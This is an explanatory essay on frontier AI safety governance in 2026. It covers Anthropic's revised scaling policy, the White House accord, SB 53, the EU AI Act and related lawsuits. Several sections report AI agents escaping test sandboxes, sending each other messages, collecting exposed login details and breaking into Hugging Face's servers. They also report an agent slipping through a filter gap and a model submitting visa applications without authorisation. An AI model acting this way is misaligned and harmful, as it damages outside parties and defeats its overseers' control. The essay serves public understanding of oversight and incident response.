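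Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding safeguards are mostly in the industry recommendations, of which Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The general promise to pause is gone. An appendix on competitors replaces it with narrower ones:

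| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no rival soon will | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed those rivals' safety, and delay until it does |
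| One rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" here means roughly able to double the pace of AI progress. The table leaves out a close race in which at least one rival is careless, the situation in which the old promise would have hurt Anthropic most. Like the repeated version of the two-lab example, the second row works only if the labs can see what the others are doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

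Anthropic must now also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated public goals and report whether it meets them. The goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken one merely because it cannot achieve it. One goal was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic finished this in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing the system with several months of bounty results. This is a concrete achievement, although Anthropic set the goal and graded the result itself. Another goal, met by April, was simply to launch some ambitious security projects.

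Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months explaining how dangerous its models are, what protections are in place, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether to approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve it.

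Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. Reviewers see a nearly complete version and must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company chooses them, but since April 2026 the trust has had to approve the choice and has been able to demand a review itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not demanded one for the August report.

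METR reviewed parts of both 2026 reports anyway. In the first, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this, and few companies invite outsiders to publish such findings.

The reviews also have limits. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for a related study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to publish its main conclusions, but the public has to trust METR's reading of the evidence.

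### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic assesses the policy's first two and a half years, crediting it with pushing staff to build better classifiers, encouraging rivals to adopt similar frameworks, and informing laws that now require such frameworks. Anthropic's chief executive puts much weight on this kind of imitation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in that practice.

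Anthropic also listed what had failed. It had expected a crossed threshold to be a clear warning that would persuade governments and other labs to act, but the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, the federal government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness. Some of the higher safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve, and RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

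Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful lab stops alone, the least careful labs set the pace and the careful lab loses its chance to do safety research. Anthropic could have nominally kept its promise by defining ASL-4 so loosely that compliance was easy, and it deserves credit for refusing to do so.

The argument predates 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that it expected from the beginning that some later safeguards would be beyond one company, but made the promise anyway. It also writes that the situation it fears, in which it stops while careless rivals continue, "has not yet arisen". The October 2024 footnote already allowed it to lower its safeguards in that situation if it admitted the overall danger and pressed the government to act. Anthropic made this exception the normal case instead of keeping the general rule and using the exception only when necessary. This removed a public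 deadline for others as well as itself.

The best defence of Anthropic's rewritten policy is that a modest promise the company will keep is better than a stronger one few insiders expect it to keep, and that the risk reports have exposed more of its reasoning to criticism than the old policy did. This defence is persuasive on transparency, but it does less to justify dropping the promise to pause, since Anthropic could have kept that promise and published the reports too. The new policy also fits poorly with the Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the thresholds, because that commitment makes no exception for when rivals are careless.

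### The threshold Anthropic has now met

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. An April revision added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the appendix's situations, but did not commit it to pausing. In May it rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The new threshold covers weapons about as deadly as COVID-19, while the old one required far deadlier weapons. However, the model must now be able to replace a scarce world-class specialist, whereas before it only had to provide significant help. Whether the new threshold is tighter or looser depends on which condition a real model would meet first.

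Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still in force in mid-November. Under this version, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly explains much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective scale by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81. The threshold is not met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes, leaving overall progress steady.

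The next dispute was over whether Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. In its August report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the report's private version, and that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards "not crossed". Because 1.97 is so close to 2, the answer depends on how one measures progress, an ambiguity Anthropic had complained about in February.

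On 10 November Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Acting on a forecast is the cautious choice, because by the time benchmarks show an acceleration, the research behind it is already over. But Zinner points out that Anthropic did not identify the models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expected. Under the 2023 design, Anthropic had to pause if it met a threshold without the required safeguards. Meeting the threshold now commits the company to its own security and monitoring plans and to outside review of heavily redacted reports, and requires a delay only in the situations described in the appendix.

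On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks. The delay was meant to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), and Amodei said it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as a pause in general release. Anthropic held the model back over a danger that the table in its own policy barely covers. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, an omission Mowshowitz had called odd in August.

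The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes wait even when no rule forces it to. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and he decides when the six weeks are over. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Investors evidently did not mind a short delay with a planned end, but the 2023 policy had promised to wait as long as the safeguards took.

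## The 2026 White House accord and the turn to binding rules

The danger behind Anthropic's November delay was unauthorised hacking. It had become a public problem in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, without many of its usual safeguards so that it could see their full ability. It ran the tests in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without direct internet access.

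OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found flaws in the service that supplied software to the sandboxes, and used the service to reach the internet and leave one another messages. Of the test problems they discussed, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Looking for answers, they collected login details that people had left exposed online, and on 11 July they began running commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

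Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and announced its role two days later. It had a system that monitors agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not been running it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

Other labs had similar incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts four cases in which Anthropic's models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident too. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, two of the companies affected by Anthropic's models learned of it only when Anthropic told them, so perhaps nobody else would have known if Anthropic had kept quiet.

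### OpenAI's pauses

No regulator ordered OpenAI to respond. It deactivated the model most responsible, brought in the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour, and published a technical report on 26 August. But outsiders had pressed it to explain itself. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI had signalled that day it would release more. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also asked for details, and for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

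OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Heath (2026) reported the pause for *TIME* in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. A week later, OpenAI wrote in its own account that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

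A second pause followed on 25 September, when OpenAI stopped training and testing its latest models. Five days earlier, an agent had used a gap in a sandbox's filters to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI said it would not restart the affected run. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* also links the pause to agents' behaviour on government websites.

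On 28 September OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The company described this as a delay.

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it watches, according to 刘 (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. The company took these steps under commercial pressure, since its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion in the second quarter and some investors wanted faster growth. In terms of the two-lab example, OpenAI chose to be careful without any guarantee that its rivals would do the same.

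But outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from a training run that went badly, as sceptics quoted in the same article pointed out. By September, a shortage of computing power was another possible motive. Altman was discussing a coordinated pause with rival labs, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had closed its $200 subscription to new customers. A company in that position gives up less by pausing training.

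The August pause was also partly a safety framework working as designed. OpenAI expected that its coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, which calls for safeguards during development. But the company acted only after a serious accident, and *The New York Times* reported that executives had dismissed internal warnings months before. The September pause is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because OpenAI stopped even though, by its own account, the incident was less serious than the earlier ones and its monitors had caught it quickly.

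### What the six companies signed

On 29 September, the day after the Astra delay, Trump met AI executives at the White House and published the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after his preferred name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though both had signed its 2023 predecessor.

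Each company agreed to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

1. **Internal controls** that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
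2. **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that assesses the same controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This design fits what went wrong at OpenAI fairly well. The company had a good monitor but was not using it on the tests that mattered. A checking team with the right remit could have noticed the gap, and an outside auditor could have caught it if the team did not. The board committee would then have known about the gap before Hugging Face did.

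However, the accord sets no penalty for neglecting a layer and makes nobody responsible for enforcement. Companies don't have to publish what their auditors find. None of the four layers requires a company to delay a model that fails its audit, so in this respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments.

The accord lacks safeguards that financial auditing has. A listed American company must by law have its accounts audited every year and publish the auditor's opinion, and a public board inspects the audit firms. Under the accord, an AI company chooses its own auditor, whose report goes to the company's directors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and calls the gap a giant loophole. The problem is real, although she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

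### How people read the accord

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He argued that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models, although the accord requires outside audits. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed but stressed that the accord was only "a start". The accord's text is compatible with both views, since it states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

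Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects that path, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs can reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. Duball, who quotes Pascal in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors but left out the Federal Trade Commission. The omission matters because the commission can treat a broken public promise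 as a deceptive business practice, which may be the closest thing to a federal penalty for ignoring the accord.

### From promises to dates

Trump gave the follow-up to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gold (2026) describes in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* how the task force told companies in October to report and fix rogue behaviour immediately, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned that late notification "will not be tolerated". But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of them, Emil Michael, is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches and jailbreaks.

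The accord itself contained no dates. On 3 December, just over nine weeks after the signing, the White House published some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
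| End of December 2026 | Make public its plan and schedule for technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for those safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and check that the company is complying |

Outsiders can check some of these, especially if the companies name their auditors. But the auditors have no deadline, and the last item commits companies only to "aim" for a meeting.

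No signatory appears to have publicly named an auditor under the accord by 6 December, but some already have part of the structure it calls for. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversaw the Hugging Face review, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given METR access to private material. Since the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", these companies might be able to comply largely by relabelling what they already do. Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, may have to build more from scratch.

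### A standards body and two bills

The FINRA-style body that Hassabis proposed in July would go further than the accord by testing frontier models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by mid-September. FINRA has power over its members because American brokers generally must belong to it to deal with the public, and because it can fine or expel them. An AI body that began with voluntary reviews would lack both sources of power, so a lab could ignore a verdict it disliked or leave, at least until the government required a review before the model could be sold.

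Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar point to Rubio-Licht about outside testing in general. She wants common measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what testers find. The accord promises meetings on standards and makes companies responsible for fixing problems, but it provides no way to tell the public about failed checks.

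Two proposals in Congress would replace some of these promises with legal requirements. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require labs to embed outside evaluators in their development work, and OpenAI supports it. Senator Mark Warner's bill would have required access to models 45 days before release, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

The government already gets early access to some models by agreement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, lists agreements between CAISI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Warner's 45 days is close to the six weeks for which Anthropic delayed its own model in November, so a leading lab can evidently tolerate a wait of that length. But Anthropic chose when to delay, and a statute would apply to every covered release, including one during a close race between labs.

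### How SB 53 turns a framework into a duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves companies to write their own safety frameworks and then makes them keep to what they wrote. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They work in four steps:

1. **Publish.** The developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
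2. **Follow.** It must comply with the framework, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does.
3. **Report.** It must tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
4. **Pay.** The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

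The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the model's release. Google's 2025 delay in publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore be harder to defend today, although Google might argue that an "experimental" release falls under the law's exemption for models shared mainly for evaluation.

The second step is the main advance over a voluntary framework, because a company that ignores its own rules now breaks the law. But the company can still change those rules, so the law mostly stops it from secretly departing from its promises. If SB 53 had covered Anthropic's 2023 policy, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause by publishing the new text with a justification, as it did anyway in February 2026.

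The reporting duty has a gap too. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or actual catastrophic harm, and the Hugging Face break-in involved none of these. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to draw out such behaviour. OpenAI could have disputed whether the break-in met each of these conditions.

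The penalty is also small for the largest labs. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so $1 million is about twenty minutes of its revenue. It is also probably far less than a lab could gain by rushing a release. The damage to a lab's reputation from a state lawsuit might matter more, but California's attorney general does not appear to have brought one under SB 53 by early December 2026.

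According to CSIS, the legislature added a requirement in July 2025 that companies hire an outside evaluator but then removed it, so companies only have to disclose whether they used one. Illinois has since approved a law, SB 315, that requires outside evaluation.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows a similar pattern, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after lawmakers facing fierce opposition had dropped mandatory outside evaluation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its enforcement cannot be judged yet.

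The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out in detail how to do this, which includes writing a safety framework and sending it to the EU's AI Office. Meta declined to sign the code but must still obey the Act, whereas a company that does not sign the American accord has no obligations under it.

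Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If OpenAI earned its second-quarter revenue in every quarter of the year, its maximum fine would be about $800 million.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over agents that had left their test environments and hacked other systems. The cases could test the limits of the Act, which exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI has said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype it never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part.

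### The lawsuits

On 12 November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to the trade publication Claims Journal, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

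Those laws are broad enough for a court to forbid a practice that no specific statute bans. But private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult when the main harm lies in the future. Nonprofits can sometimes meet the test by showing they diverted staff and money to fight the practice. A judge would then have to decide, without a legislated standard, how much risk is unfair, and might well prefer to leave that to lawmakers. If the leaders' warnings decided such a case, other executives would have a reason to say less about danger in public.

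The plaintiffs in an earlier proposed class action over the Hugging Face incident are asking for less and may find it easier to win. Duball reports that they accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law against unauthorised computer access, and argue that it cannot excuse itself by saying that its agents acted autonomously. They can point to a break-in that OpenAI has already described in detail. Here too, candour creates legal risk, and companies may come to see voluntary disclosure as riskier than silence. A legal duty to report incidents would lessen that problem by penalising silence as well.

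### The objections to binding rules

Companies and the Trump administration complain that differing state laws create a costly patchwork. They are partly right, because a developer must learn several definitions and deadlines. Yet CSIS found that the American and international rules it compared share the same core elements: a framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk reduction. A company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours would meet New York's deadline and usually California's too. The patchwork objection also supports having one federal law more than having none, and OpenAI uses it to argue for a federal law.

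Gavoor's worry that statutes quickly become outdated has some support in Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier task force on AI. This is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but it is a much weaker objection to SB 53, which lets each company update its own methods. Meta objected to the EU code on different grounds, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act itself.

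Companies also want the freedom to fit safeguards to their own products, which CSIS suggests is why the lightest rules are those that industry helped to write. Lawmakers in California and New York dropped outside audits as a legal requirement in 2025, but six companies promised them voluntarily a year later. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for those six any longer, but not all of them have accepted that someone outside the company should see the results and be able to act on them.
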